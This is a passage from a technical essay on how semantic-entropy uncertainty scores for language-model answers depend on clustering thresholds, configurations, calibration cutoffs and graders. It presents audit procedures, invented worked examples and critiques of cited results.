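If the year is what matters, 0.80 is the only threshold in the table that ever gives the right groups, but it is also the only unstable one, so a developer who chose by stability would reject it. With fifty answers, nearly every sample contains "November 1989", and the instability at 0.80 falls to 0.004. All four thresholds are then practically stable, so stability no longer helps to choose between them. Ben-David and colleagues found the same pattern for K-means, although the mechanism is different.

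Low instability does not guarantee a reproducible score either, because instability measures only whether the grouping rule changes. At a threshold of 0.95, the rule never changes, but the score still varies with the number of answers in each group.

The idea of mass near a boundary also carries over, with pairs of answers in place of single items. Suppose a change of encoder or input format shifts a pair's similarity $s$ by more than $\gamma$ with probability at most $\delta$. If the threshold is $t$, the expected share of pairs whose verdict changes is at most

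$$\delta+P\bigl(|s-t|\le\gamma\bigr)$$

Among the 45 Berlin pairs, 12 have a similarity within 0.03 of a threshold of 0.80, so at most 12 verdicts can change if no similarity shifts by more than 0.03. Even a few changed verdicts can regroup many of the answers, however. If the four pairs at 0.82 fell to 0.79, only 9% of the verdicts would change, but four of the ten answers would move to a different group.

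K-means can be stable even when many points lie near the boundary between clusters. Similarly, a large share of pairs can have similarities near the threshold without the groups changing when the threshold moves. For example, twelve Berlin pairs have a similarity of exactly 0.74, but moving the threshold past that value changes no groups.

The large-sample results do not carry over to sets of ten answers. They require cluster centres that vary only slightly from sample to sample, and ten answers are far too few for that. Shamir and Tishby also assume data with a continuous density, whereas sampled answers are often a few texts repeated exactly. Liu's guarantee for spectral clustering is also a large-sample result.

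Most of the theory also fixes the number of groups in advance, while a program that groups answers by a threshold has to discover it. *Clustering is Easy When ... What?* (Ben-David, 2015) describes a similar task, finding duplicate patient records across hospital databases when the number of patients is unknown. Ben-David notes that existing theory does not adequately describe such tasks, and that then-recent work on using stability to choose the number of groups had reached mainly negative conclusions.

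The results for actual K-means depend on random starting centres, which threshold methods don't have. The greedy procedure of Kuhn and colleagues depends in a roughly similar way on the order of the answers, and changing that order can move the Berlin partition by a distance of 0.4. But no theorem connects such jumps to a wrong number of groups.

### Stable under resampling, different across configurations

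The theorems about instability don't show how closely two configurations will agree, because they concern resampling, which changes the answers under a fixed configuration. Measuring how much a score depends on design choices requires changing the configuration while keeping the same answers. Von Luxburg mentions a related approach, in which several algorithms cluster one dataset and a further step combines their results, but leaves it outside her survey.

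The thresholds of 0.95 and 0.70 are both stable in the table above, but on the same ten Berlin answers they give partitions that are 0.6 apart and scores of 1.28 and 0. Two teams, each using one of these thresholds, could reproduce their own groups perfectly and still make opposite decisions about the answer.

Two clustering methods can also agree with each other while both are unstable across samples. Single linkage and DBSCAN with a minimum neighbourhood of 2 agree on every sample of Berlin answers, but at a threshold of 0.80 the groups they produce change from one sample to the next. Neither agreement between methods nor agreement across samples shows that the groups are right, and even correct groups would not reveal a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

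## Measuring how much a score depends on its settings

Published results rarely show how much a score depends on its settings, because papers that choose different settings usually differ in other ways. For example, Hoche and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, while Karimi and colleagues report 0.77. The first team averaged over three models, drew twenty answers per question at a temperature of 1, grouped them with an entailment model and graded answers with a language model. The second team drew ten answers at a temperature of 0.3, grouped them by their embeddings and counted an answer as correct if its embedding was close enough to the reference answer's. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

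Comparing results for a single model reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. For Mistral-7B, Hoche and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.60, while Karimi and colleagues report 0.73 for a baseline modelled on the original method. The margin of error for the 0.60 is about 0.04, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference of 0.13. The difference is also larger than the average gain of 0.116 that Hoche and colleagues got from their new encoder. An AUROC from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for a method in another.

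### An audit on stored answers

To measure the effect of the settings alone, a developer has to keep the same answers and change only the configuration. The developer can do this in five steps.

1. Take several hundred questions like those the system will receive. For each one, sample and store several batches of ten answers. Grade one further answer per question, and use the same grades throughout.
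2. List the configurations to compare, with a reason for each, before computing any results.
3. Compute every configuration's score for every question on the first batch of answers.
4. Compare the partitions, the rankings and the decisions.
5. Score the other batches to find out how much changes when only the answers are new.

Sampling answers takes most of the computation. Alongside *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian released several datasets for estimating semantic entropy, so that researchers without access to GPUs, the processors that run large models, can work on better estimators. Stored answers also let a developer fix a bug in the scoring code and recompute the scores without sampling again.

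The comparisons take little time by contrast. An entailment model needs about 0.3 seconds for the 90 comparisons among ten answers, based on the timings of Hoche and colleagues, or two and a half minutes for 500 questions. Once the program has stored the results, it can try other thresholds, algorithms and formulas with almost no extra computation. Three comparison models with three thresholds each, three algorithms and two formulas make 54 configurations.

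Some settings, such as the temperature and the prompt, change the answers themselves, so each new value needs its own batches. The program can test a smaller number of answers by leaving some out of an existing batch. The number of answers greatly affects the score. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) measured semantic entropy for GPT-4o's solutions to 175 programming problems, and the mean rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty.

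### Which configurations belong on the list

Step 2 borrows from multiverse analysis, a response to the same problem in psychology. *IPMAN* (2026) traces the idea to Steegen and colleagues, who proposed in 2016 that researchers repeat an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. Researchers often plot the results as a specification curve, which sorts the outcomes and marks the choices that produced each one.

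*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) repeated a published study under many reasonable combinations of choices, and only a few gave a result similar to the original. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) examined 960 combinations of choices for one study in computational social science. In machine learning, *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) proposed reporting results for all reasonable settings. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) found that claims about which training algorithm is better depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

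Most multiverse analyses track a continuous estimate, such as a regression coefficient. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) instead maps which choices leave a discrete outcome unchanged and where it switches. An audit of an uncertainty score needs to track both the score and the decision based on it, because a large change in the score may not affect the decision, while a tiny one may reverse it.

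Testing more configurations does not automatically make an audit better. *IPMAN* cites Auspurg's criticism of a multiverse with 3.6 billion specifications, many of them poorly justified, which made the results look more uncertain than they were. An audit would have the same problem if it included a similarity threshold so loose that nearly all answers fell into one group. A configuration belongs in the audit if someone could defend it without knowing its AUROC, for example because its groups agreed with groups made by people on a small sample. It must also fit the purpose, so a rule that compares only years is not a reasonable alternative if users need exact dates.

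Writing the list of configurations first prevents the developer from dropping those that turn out badly. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) show how to do this with existing data in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*. They reanalysed published outputs with 35 uncertainty methods, and fixed all 595 pairs of methods, the correctness labels and the data split before making any new comparison.

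### Comparing partitions

The adjusted Rand index compares two partitions by counting pairs of answers. Suppose the first partition groups $a$ pairs together, the second groups $b$ pairs, and $R$ pairs are together in both. For $n$ answers, the index is

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{R-E}{\tfrac12(a+b)-E},\qquad E=\frac{ab}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$E$ is the average number of shared pairs when the answers are shuffled and the group sizes stay the same. The index is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

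The variation of information uses entropy instead:

$$\text{VI}(P,Q)=2H(P\wedge Q)-H(P)-H(Q)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the group shares, and $P\wedge Q$ is the partition that puts two answers in the same group only if $P$ and $Q$ both do. The result is 0 for identical partitions and at most $\ln n$.

The table applies both measures to partitions of the ten invented Berlin answers from earlier sections.

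| Group sizes in the two partitions | Adjusted Rand index | Variation of information (nats) | Change in semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 2 and 4, 4, 2 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 5, 3, 2 and 4, 4, 2 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 8, 2 and 4, 4, 2 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 and 8, 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The variation of information is the better guide to the score because the counting form of semantic entropy can never change by more than this amount. $P\wedge Q$ is at least as fine as both $P$ and $Q$, so $H(P\wedge Q)-H(P)$ and $H(P\wedge Q)-H(Q)$ are both at least zero. The variation of information is their sum, and the change in the score is their difference. In the second row the two quantities are nearly equal, so two different partitions give almost the same score.

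The adjusted Rand index can exaggerate small differences between configurations when a model is confident and most of its answers fall in one group. If one configuration puts all ten answers in one group and another separates a single answer, the index is 0, the same as for unrelated partitions. An average over many questions can therefore be low even when only a few answers change groups. Reporting the share of questions with identical partitions helps readers interpret the average. If both configurations put everything in one group, the formula divides zero by zero, and the program should count the result as 1.

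### Comparing rankings

Spearman's rank correlation shows how similarly two configurations order all the questions. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. A system that withholds only the most uncertain answers depends on one end of the ranking, so the audit should also compare the top 10%, 20% and 30% of questions under each configuration. The Jaccard similarity measures how much these lists overlap. If each list contains a share $k$ of the questions, two unrelated rankings have an expected overlap of about

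$$J_{\text{chance}}=\frac{k}{2-k}$$

Ties can distort this comparison. If 80% of the questions have a semantic entropy of 0, a list of the top 30% must take a third of its members from the tied questions. Two programs may then produce different lists just because their files are in a different order. Breaking the ties at random many times and averaging the results removes this effect.

AUROC belongs in the audit too, but it depends on the mix of questions. Movahhedrad and colleagues studied 11,019 outputs from one language model on four tasks. For 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method had a higher AUROC on each task but a lower AUROC when the tasks were mixed in certain proportions. This can happen because AUROC on mixed questions also compares wrong answers from one task with right answers from another. All 66 reversals disappeared after the researchers aligned each method's scores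 across the tasks by rank. Checking the correctness labels also changed several of the reversals.

Changing the definition of success can also change which configuration looks best. Pishehvar and colleagues distinguish between predicting that the small model is wrong and predicting that it is wrong while the large one is right. Small-model errors usually become more likely as questions get harder, but cases where only the large model is right are most likely at medium difficulty, because both models fail on the hardest questions.

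They also recommend testing a simple baseline that uses only the question's difficulty. On synthetic arithmetic problems, a rule based on the number of digits and operations matched semantic entropy almost exactly. In such a case, two configurations can rank the questions similarly only because both follow difficulty, and neither adds information beyond what is in the question.

### Comparing decisions

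Let $d_A(q)$ be 1 if configuration $A$ withholds the answer to question $q$ and 0 if it accepts it. For $N$ questions, the flip rate between two configurations is

$$F(A,B)=\frac1N\sum_{q}\bigl|d_A(q)-d_B(q)\bigr|$$

The developer should measure how often decisions flip between two configurations, first with the same cutoff for both and then with a separate cutoff for each. The shared cutoff shows what happens if someone changes a setting without updating the cutoff. The separate cutoffs should be chosen so that both configurations withhold about the same share of answers. Any flips that remain occur because the configurations rank answers differently, so recalibration cannot remove them. For scale, two unrelated scores that each withhold 30% of answers would disagree on 42% of questions.

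Published summaries usually give too little information to determine the flip rate. For example, when Karimi and colleagues varied the sentence encoder, AUROC barely changed and the share of accepted questions stayed between 73.7% and 74.2%, but they don't report how many questions switched between accepted and withheld. If the encoders agree on which answers are correct, the published acceptance and error rates for the two extreme encoders are consistent with a flip rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 27%.

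Many configurations produce an unwieldy number of pairs. Research on ordinary classifiers offers two summaries. Ambiguity is the share of cases whose decision changes under at least one alternative, and discrepancy is the largest share that any single alternative changes. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) applied them to models whose accuracy was within 1% of a baseline's. Across eight datasets, between 4% and 53% of people received conflicting predictions. In one analysis, a single alternative model changed the prediction for 17% of people.

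In a dataset on violent reoffending, those conflicts affected 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians. An audit of uncertainty scores should likewise report flips by type of question, because a setting that has little effect overall may have a large effect on questions about dates or drug names.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that if a system abstained on every contested case, its abstention rate would equal the ambiguity. Adding alternatives can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so a figure based on 54 configurations is not comparable with one based on five.

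### An invented example with a steady AUROC

Suppose a developer audits two configurations on 100 questions, of which the model answered 60 correctly. Configuration A puts dates that differ in precision, such as "1989" and "November 1989", in separate clusters. Configuration B groups such dates together but separates a name with a title from the same name without one. The decision cutoff is 0.6.

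| Kind of question | Right | Wrong | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten answers agree under both | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Same date, two levels of precision | 10 | 5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Same name, with and without a title | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Answers disagree | 0 | 25 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Configurations A and B make opposite decisions on 29 of the 100 questions, and 20 of those 29 answers are correct. Yet the two configurations are nearly the same on three overall measures. AUROC is 0.844 under A and 0.831 under B. A withholds 40 answers and B withholds 39. The answers A accepts are correct 83% of the time, compared with 82% for B.

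AUROC doesn't show the difference between the two configurations because their errors balance out. Each wrongly raises the scores of ten correct answers, but not the same ten. Comparing the most uncertain questions doesn't show it either, because the 25 questions with real disagreement rank highest under both configurations, so the top 25% contains the same questions. The rank correlation of 0.68 does show a difference. Resetting the cutoffs would barely help, because the two configurations already withhold almost the same number of answers.

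### Separating design from chance

Some decisions would change between runs even with the same settings. In an earlier example, a model gave one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and with ten samples the score was at least 0.50 in 26% of runs. With a cutoff of 0.4, two runs of the same configuration would therefore reach opposite decisions 39% of the time. A flip rate between configurations means little unless it is compared with the flip rate between repeated runs of the same configuration.

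The stored batches make it possible to separate the two effects. Let $p_A$ be the chance that configuration $A$ withholds the answer to a given question when it scores a fresh batch, and define $p_B$ in the same way. Let $F_A$ be the flip rate between two batches under $A$, and $F_B$ the same under $B$. Finally, let $F_{AB}$ be the flip rate when $A$ scores one batch and $B$ scores a different one. A little algebra gives

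$$F_{AB}-\tfrac12\,(F_A+F_B)=\text{mean over questions of }(p_A-p_B)^2$$

The right-hand side is zero only if the two configurations withhold each question at the same rate, so it measures the effect of design after removing that of sampling.

To continue the invented example, suppose decisions differ between two fresh batches of answers on 12% of questions under A and 14% under B. With A on one batch and B on another, they differ on 33%. Sampling alone accounts for 13 of those percentage points, the average of 12 and 14, and the choice of configuration adds the other 20. If that last figure had been 14% instead of 33%, further work on the configuration would hardly make decisions more reproducible, and drawing more answers would probably help more.

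This calculation can lead to a different conclusion from the flip rate on stored answers. Two configurations may each withhold a question half the time, but on different batches of answers. They then often disagree on the same batch, although neither is stricter on that question. The flip rate captures this disagreement, so it shows whether a particular user's result depends on the settings. The calculation shows whether the settings change how often the system withholds a question in the long run.

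The batches must not share answers, or the redrawn scores will look too stable. A hundred stored answers provide ten separate batches of ten. The number of questions also limits precision. A flip rate of 29% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points with 100 questions and 2 points with 500. AUROC values are uncertain estimates too, as McCabe and colleagues note, so the developer should resample the questions and recompute the difference between two configurations each time.

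### The argument that these methods are clustering

Chen and colleagues argue that dependence on settings is built into the whole family of methods. Semantic entropy groups answers explicitly, while the Laplacian eigenvalue score estimates the number of groups without assigning answers to them. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(True), a score based on asking the model whether its own answer is true, by plotting the model's hidden states. The states for high and low values of P(True) fall in separate regions of the plot.

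Chen and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores share a known problem of clustering, where different settings give different groups and no internal measure can show which groups are right. The argument is strongest for semantic entropy. The plot is weak evidence in the case of P(True), because the model computes that probability from its hidden states, and some separation would be likely whether or not the process is usefully called clustering. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is different for P(True).

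Their own measurements compare the questions that three methods rate as most uncertain. The questions come from QASC and the answers from Qwen2.5-32B. The last row, which is not in their paper, gives the overlap expected by chance.

| Jaccard similarity | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and eigenvalue score | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
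| Eigenvalue score and P(True) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Two unrelated rankings | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

For semantic entropy and P(True), the two lists share about 15% of their questions at the 10% cutoff, 27% at 20% and 37% at 30%. Random lists would share 10%, 20% and 30%. The overlap at the 10% cutoff may be due to chance. With 900 questions, for example, each list would have 90 questions at that cutoff. Two random lists would share 9 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, and the reported overlap corresponds to about 13. With the same number of questions, the overlap at the 30% cutoff would be clearly above chance.

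The eigenvalue score agrees more with P(True) than with semantic entropy, which is odd because, of the three, only the eigenvalue score and semantic entropy compare sampled answers with each other. Ties may partly explain this, since semantic entropy can take only a limited number of values and a fairly capable model will often give ten answers with the same meaning.

The table compares whole methods, not settings of one method. On settings, Chen and colleagues mostly cite earlier work on the number of answers, the entailment threshold, the temperature and the wording of the prompt. They also reproduce a figure in which the ranking of methods changes with the threshold for grading an answer as correct, but that threshold is not a setting of the uncertainty score. Their claim about settings is plausible, and the threshold sweeps described earlier support it, but Chen and colleagues do not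 test it with their own data.

### The area under the stability curve

Chen and colleagues compare tuning a method and reporting only its best result to p-hacking, where a researcher tries many analyses and publishes the one that worked. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* comes close to this, since it chooses its settings by AUROC for each model and dataset. The best settings were stricter for Falcon-7B-Instruct than for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Cross-validation reduces the risk of overfitting to particular questions, but the result doesn't show how the method would perform with settings chosen for another model.

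As a remedy, Chen and colleagues want researchers to report the area under the stability curve. The researcher varies a setting $h$ continuously, plots AUROC against it and computes the area under the plot. Dividing by the width of the range keeps the result on the scale of AUROC:

$$\text{AUSC}=\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \text{AUROC}(h)\,dh$$

This area is harder to inflate than a single best value, but it depends on the range from $a$ to $b$. In the threshold sweep by Karimi and colleagues, the area is 0.76 for cosine distances from 0.10 to 0.70 and 0.80 for distances from 0.20 to 0.50. A rival method with a constant AUROC of 0.78 would therefore score higher over the wide range but not over the narrow one. A researcher who chooses the range after seeing the curve can still determine which method scores higher.

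Their temperature example has the same problem. They suggest a range from 0 to 1 and note that AUROC often falls to 0.5 near 0 because the sampled answers become identical. Including temperatures near 0 lowers the area for every sampling method, although nobody would choose such temperatures to measure disagreement.

Despite its name, the area measures average performance, not stability. A method that stays at 0.75 has the same area as one that rises steadily from 0.65 to 0.85. The curve also covers only one setting at a time, and it would not show flips like those in the invented example, where AUROC changed by only 0.013. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues ask more simply for AUROC at different parameter values. The full curve, over a range fixed in advance, is more informative than its area.

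### Whether sensitivity is useful

Chen and colleagues also consider the objection that sensitivity is an advantage because settings such as the temperature and the entailment threshold let engineers adapt a system to the risk they are willing to accept. For example, engineers might choose a strict score for a hospital and a loose one for a quiz app.

They reply that the decision cutoff already serves this purpose, since moving it trades missed errors against false alarms in a predictable way. In their view, the score itself should stay the same across the whole range of reasonable settings. They add that the best settings are often unknown in practice, because the questions change after deployment or the application dictates how the model generates its answers.

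The reply works well for settings that have no meaning to the user, such as the order of the answers or the choice between two similar encoders. It is less convincing for settings that define which answers count as the same. Whether "1989" matches "9 November 1989" depends on whether the user needs the day, and a single cutoff applied to every question cannot account for that. Ignoring the difference would make the score more stable but less useful. The developer should therefore first decide what counts as the same answer, based on the system's purpose, and then audit only configurations that implement that decision.

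## Using a score to accept, reject or escalate answers

A change of settings affects users only if it moves a score across the decision cutoff. How often that happens depends on how many questions have scores close to the cutoff. With ten answers per question, groups of questions share the same score.

### Blocks of tied questions

Ten answers can be split into 42 different sets of group sizes. Within each of three pairs of these sets, the entropy is the same (for example, 6, 2, 1, 1 and 4, 3, 3 both give 1.089), so the counting form of semantic entropy can take only 39 values. The table lists the lowest seven.

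| Group sizes | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.325 |
| 8, 2 | 0.500 |
| 7, 3 | 0.611 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.639 |
| 6, 4 | 0.673 |
| 5, 5 | 0.693 |

Questions whose answers form groups of the same sizes get the same score, so a cutoff accepts or withholds them together. Raising the cutoff from 0.33 to 0.49 changes no decisions, but raising it from 0.60 to 0.70 accepts four more kinds of split, including an even split.

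Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, show how large such a block can be. They ran 130 prompts five times each on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a format to follow. Their program reduced every output to a number, a letter or a pass or fail, so it needed no comparison model. It accepted the majority answer if the entropy was at or below the cutoff.

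| Cutoff | Answers accepted | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.6 | 94.2% | 84.2% |
| 0.7 and above | nearly all | about 81% |

A small change in the cutoff near 0.5 can change which answers are accepted, although Arana and colleagues conclude that any cutoff below 0.6 works without careful tuning. When one answer in five disagrees with the other four, the entropy is 0.5004, so a cutoff of 0.501 accepts the majority answer and a cutoff of 0.500 withholds it. The higher cutoff accepts 520 majority answers. The lower one withholds 69 of them, and slightly more than half of those 69 are wrong.

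Calibration procedures make this worse because they usually set the cutoff equal to an observed score. The choice between "above" and "at or above" then determines the decision for every answer with that score. A rounding error in the last digit can also change these decisions if two programs add the terms in different orders. Moving the cutoff midway between that score and the next higher one avoids both problems without changing any decision.

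A cutoff can also create a pattern that isn't in the data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that models state in words with the confidence implied by their behaviour. With a cutoff of 0.5, 90 of 831 items combined low stated confidence with high behavioural confidence, and only 9 showed the reverse. Most of this imbalance came from the cutoff, because calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5 in eight of the nine test conditions. Without the cutoff, the average difference between the two kinds of confidence was −0.006.

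### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration replaces a guessed cutoff with one computed from graded examples. Karimi and colleagues use it as follows.

1. Fix the whole configuration, then run it on a set of calibration questions with known answers.
2. Grade the answer that the system would return for each question, and keep only the scores of the $m$ questions with a correct answer.
3. Choose a tolerance $\alpha$, such as 0.10, and sort these scores from lowest to highest.
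4. Set the cutoff $\hat\tau$ to the score in position $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Accept the answer to a new question if its score is at most $\hat\tau$.

With 600 correct answers and $\alpha = 0.10$, the cutoff is the 541st lowest score. (Karimi and colleagues describe a plain 90% quantile, which would be the 540th. The difference matters only for small calibration sets.)

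The method requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all of them are random draws from the same stream. If the answer to the new question is correct, its score is equally likely to take any of the 601 positions among the correct answers' scores, so it falls in one of the first 541 with probability 541/601, or just over 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument holds however good or bad the score is, so it still applies when the comparison model is bad.

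The theorem therefore states that

$$P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{correct}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This limits how many correct answers the system withholds. The paper's abstract describes a different guarantee, that "the error rate among the accepted responses remains bounded" by the user's tolerance. The theorem does not imply this, because that error rate also depends on how many wrong answers the model gives and how many of them the system accepts.

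In the paper's measurements for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a cutoff that accepts 90% of the correct answers also accepts 28.6% of the wrong ones. If these two rates stay the same, the share of accepted answers that are wrong varies greatly with the model's accuracy.

| Correct among all answers | Answers accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 50% | 59% | 24% |
| 25% | 44% | 49% |

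All three rows satisfy the theorem with $\alpha = 0.10$, but the error rate is near 10% only by coincidence, when the model is right about three times in four.

In their main test, Karimi and colleagues used 1,200 questions for calibration and 800 for testing. The last column of the next table is derived from the other three and is not in their paper. The derivation works because dividing the correct answers accepted by the coverage gives the share of correct answers in the whole test set.

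| $\alpha$ | Coverage (correct answers accepted) | All answers accepted | Wrong among accepted | Implied share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.1% | 55.4% | 4.4% | 55% |
| 0.10 | 92.3% | 75.8% | 8.8% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 83.5% | 89.4% | 17.8% | 88% |

These results cannot all come from the procedure described, because one model can't have three different accuracies on one test set. The acceptance rates also fall as $\alpha$ gets smaller, when they should rise because a smaller $\alpha$ raises the cutoff. The experiments may have used a different rule, perhaps one meant to limit the error among accepted answers, which stays just below $\alpha$ in every row. The middle row fits the paper's other measurements, but the table as a whole is not good evidence that the published procedure keeps the error among accepted answers below $\alpha$.

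### What the guarantee leaves open

The 90% coverage is an average over both questions and possible calibration sets. With 600 correct calibration answers, the true coverage of a particular cutoff will usually be between 88% and 92%, but with only 60 it can easily be as low as 83%. Coverage can also differ by type of question. It might be 98% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones.

The guarantee also does not determine which questions pass. In the hypothetical audit in the previous section, two configurations each accepted 50 of the 60 correct answers, so both would meet a coverage target of 80%, but they made opposite decisions on 20 of those answers.

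Changing the settings after calibration removes the guarantee. Karimi and colleagues note that a different encoder does not invalidate it as long as calibration and use share the same procedure. But if someone later adds an input template that makes the entailment model stricter, scores rise and the old cutoff withholds more correct answers than $\alpha$ allows. Switching from nats to base-10 logarithms lowers scores, so coverage goes up, and a check of coverage alone would miss the extra wrong answers.

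A developer can also break the guarantee, less obviously, by choosing the configuration on the calibration questions. If they try 54 configurations and keep the one that accepts the most answers, they have picked scores that look good on those particular questions. To keep the guarantee, they have to choose the configuration on a separate set of questions.

Limiting the error rate among accepted answers takes a different procedure. The developer starts at the strictest cutoff, counts the wrong answers among those accepted, and computes a 95% upper limit on their true error rate. If the limit is below the tolerance, the developer tries the next strictest cutoff, continuing until one fails, and then uses the last cutoff that passed. This needs a lot of data, since showing that the error rate is below 1% requires 299 accepted answers with no errors. The procedure can also fail to find any usable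 cutoff. In the experiment by Arana and colleagues, the strictest cutoff accepted only unanimous answers, and 9.5% of those were wrong, so no cutoff could have met a tolerance of 5%.

### Passing the question to a larger model

A system that escalates has to predict whether the larger model will do better. Pishehvar and colleagues tested this on 250 GSM8K problems with Gemma-3 models of 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, and reported each model's accuracy.

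| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 28.4% | 8.8% |
| Small model wrong | 20.0% | 42.8% |

The large model corrects less than a third of the small model's errors. Semantic entropy is computed from the small model's answers alone, so it provides little information to distinguish the 20.0% of questions that only the large model gets right from the 42.8% that both models get wrong. It predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but the errors that the large model would correct with an AUROC of only 0.734. Reporting one of these figures without specifying which one is the first of five mistakes discussed in the paper, which is subtitled *Five Ways to Fool Yourself*.

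Leaving out the difficulty baseline can also make a score look more useful than it is. Semantic entropy had equally good AUROC values on synthetic arithmetic and GSM8K, but on synthetic arithmetic it did no better than the baseline. On GSM8K, semantic entropy reached 0.871 and the baseline only 0.649, even though the baseline used the number of steps in the reference solution, which no working system would have.

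A benchmark can also leave no room for improvement. Even a perfect router can improve on always using the large model only where the small model is right and the large model is wrong. Such questions made up 8.8% of GSM8K. They made up only 2.1% of the synthetic problems, so no score could have helped much on those. A pilot sample of PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, had none.

The fourth mistake is to count the sampling as free. If a large-model answer costs $\gamma$ times as much as a small-model answer, the system samples $k$ answers per question and it escalates a share $r$ of the questions, then routing is cheaper than always using the large model only if

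$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

With ten answers and 56% of questions escalated, $\gamma$ has to exceed 23, about twice the ratio for this pair of models.

Finally, results may reverse from one dataset to another. The small model's average token probability predicted its errors worse than guessing on synthetic arithmetic (0.43) but better than guessing on GSM8K (0.65). A method that needs less computation looks up similar past questions and checks whether the large model got them right. It predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908 on synthetic arithmetic but only 0.518 on GSM8K. Pishehvar and colleagues had predicted this drop. On the synthetic problems, a question's nearest neighbours predicted its difficulty almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.98), so the method was in effect looking up difficulty. On GSM8K, the correlation was 0.23.

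Routing by semantic entropy did improve accuracy on GSM8K. With 56% of questions escalated to the large model, the system got 52.8% right, against 48.4% for the large model alone and 43.5% for escalating the same number at random. Compared with the large model alone, the system got 16 more questions right by keeping the smaller model's answers but lost 5 that the large model would have got right, a net gain of 11 out of 250. The escalation rate was chosen because it worked best on these same questions, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

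The cutoff mattered here too. With a default cutoff of 0.5, the lookup method made the right decision about whether to escalate on 73% of questions, whereas never escalating would have been right on 80%.

### How the grader affects the verdict

Measuring calibration or AUROC requires marking each answer right or wrong. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the marking affects the comparison of methods. GPT-4o-mini graded answers to 926 QASC questions on a continuous scale, and an answer counted as correct if its grade exceeded a threshold, which was set at 0.5, 0.7 and then 0.9. The paper compared six confidence measures based on the model's internals, using the same answers and confidence values at each threshold. The probability of the whole answer ranked third at 0.5, fifth at 0.7 and first at 0.9.

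Random grading errors do less harm than systematic ones. If half the answers are wrong and the grader mislabels 15% of each kind at random, an AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.71. Every method moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the order changes only by chance. Systematic errors can favour one method over another. A grader that marks long answers as correct will lower the measured AUROC of an uncertainty score that rises with length. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, random label noise was enough to reorder the methods, and they expect real graders to cause more trouble because real grading errors are not random.

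Their remedy is to use multiple-choice questions, where the right option is known. The program presents each option as though the model had written it, and the confidence measure has to score the right option above the others. On QASC, this test ranked confidence measures in nearly the same order as the strictest grading did. But it works only for measures that score a particular answer. It can't evaluate semantic entropy, which gives one number per question regardless of the option inserted.

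Grading errors also shift a conformal cutoff. A wrong answer that passes the embedding test of Karimi and colleagues enters the calibration set as a correct one. If such answers tend to have high scores, they raise the cutoff, and the guarantee then applies to answers that the grader marks as correct, including some that are wrong.

A software bug can do as much damage. For PopQA, Pishehvar and colleagues first searched only the last sentence of each response for the correct name, which often appeared in an earlier sentence, so the models looked weak. Grading the full response raised the large model's measured accuracy from 12% to 28% and the small model's from 4% to 12%.

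### Confident errors

The experiment by Arana and colleagues removes almost every clustering choice, because the answers are numbers or letters, which either match or don't. Many wrong answers were still accepted.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers agree | 381 | 40 |
| At least one differs | 38 | 61 |

Forty of the 101 errors had an entropy of zero. Any reasonable configuration would also give them zero entropy, and any cutoff that accepts any answers would accept these 40.

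More samples would expose some of these repeated wrong answers. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time will give it five times out of five in 33% of runs, but ten times out of ten in only 11%. No number of samples would expose a wrong answer that the model always gives.

The same 40 errors limited a repair step in that experiment. When the answers disagreed, the program prompted the model again to reason step by step, which raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%. That is 480 of 520 correct, exactly the result of fixing all 61 flagged errors and none of the other 40. Applying the repair to every answer gave 100%. This is hard to believe because GPT-4o-mini had scored 60% on the multiple-choice questions, so the repair or its grading may be faulty.

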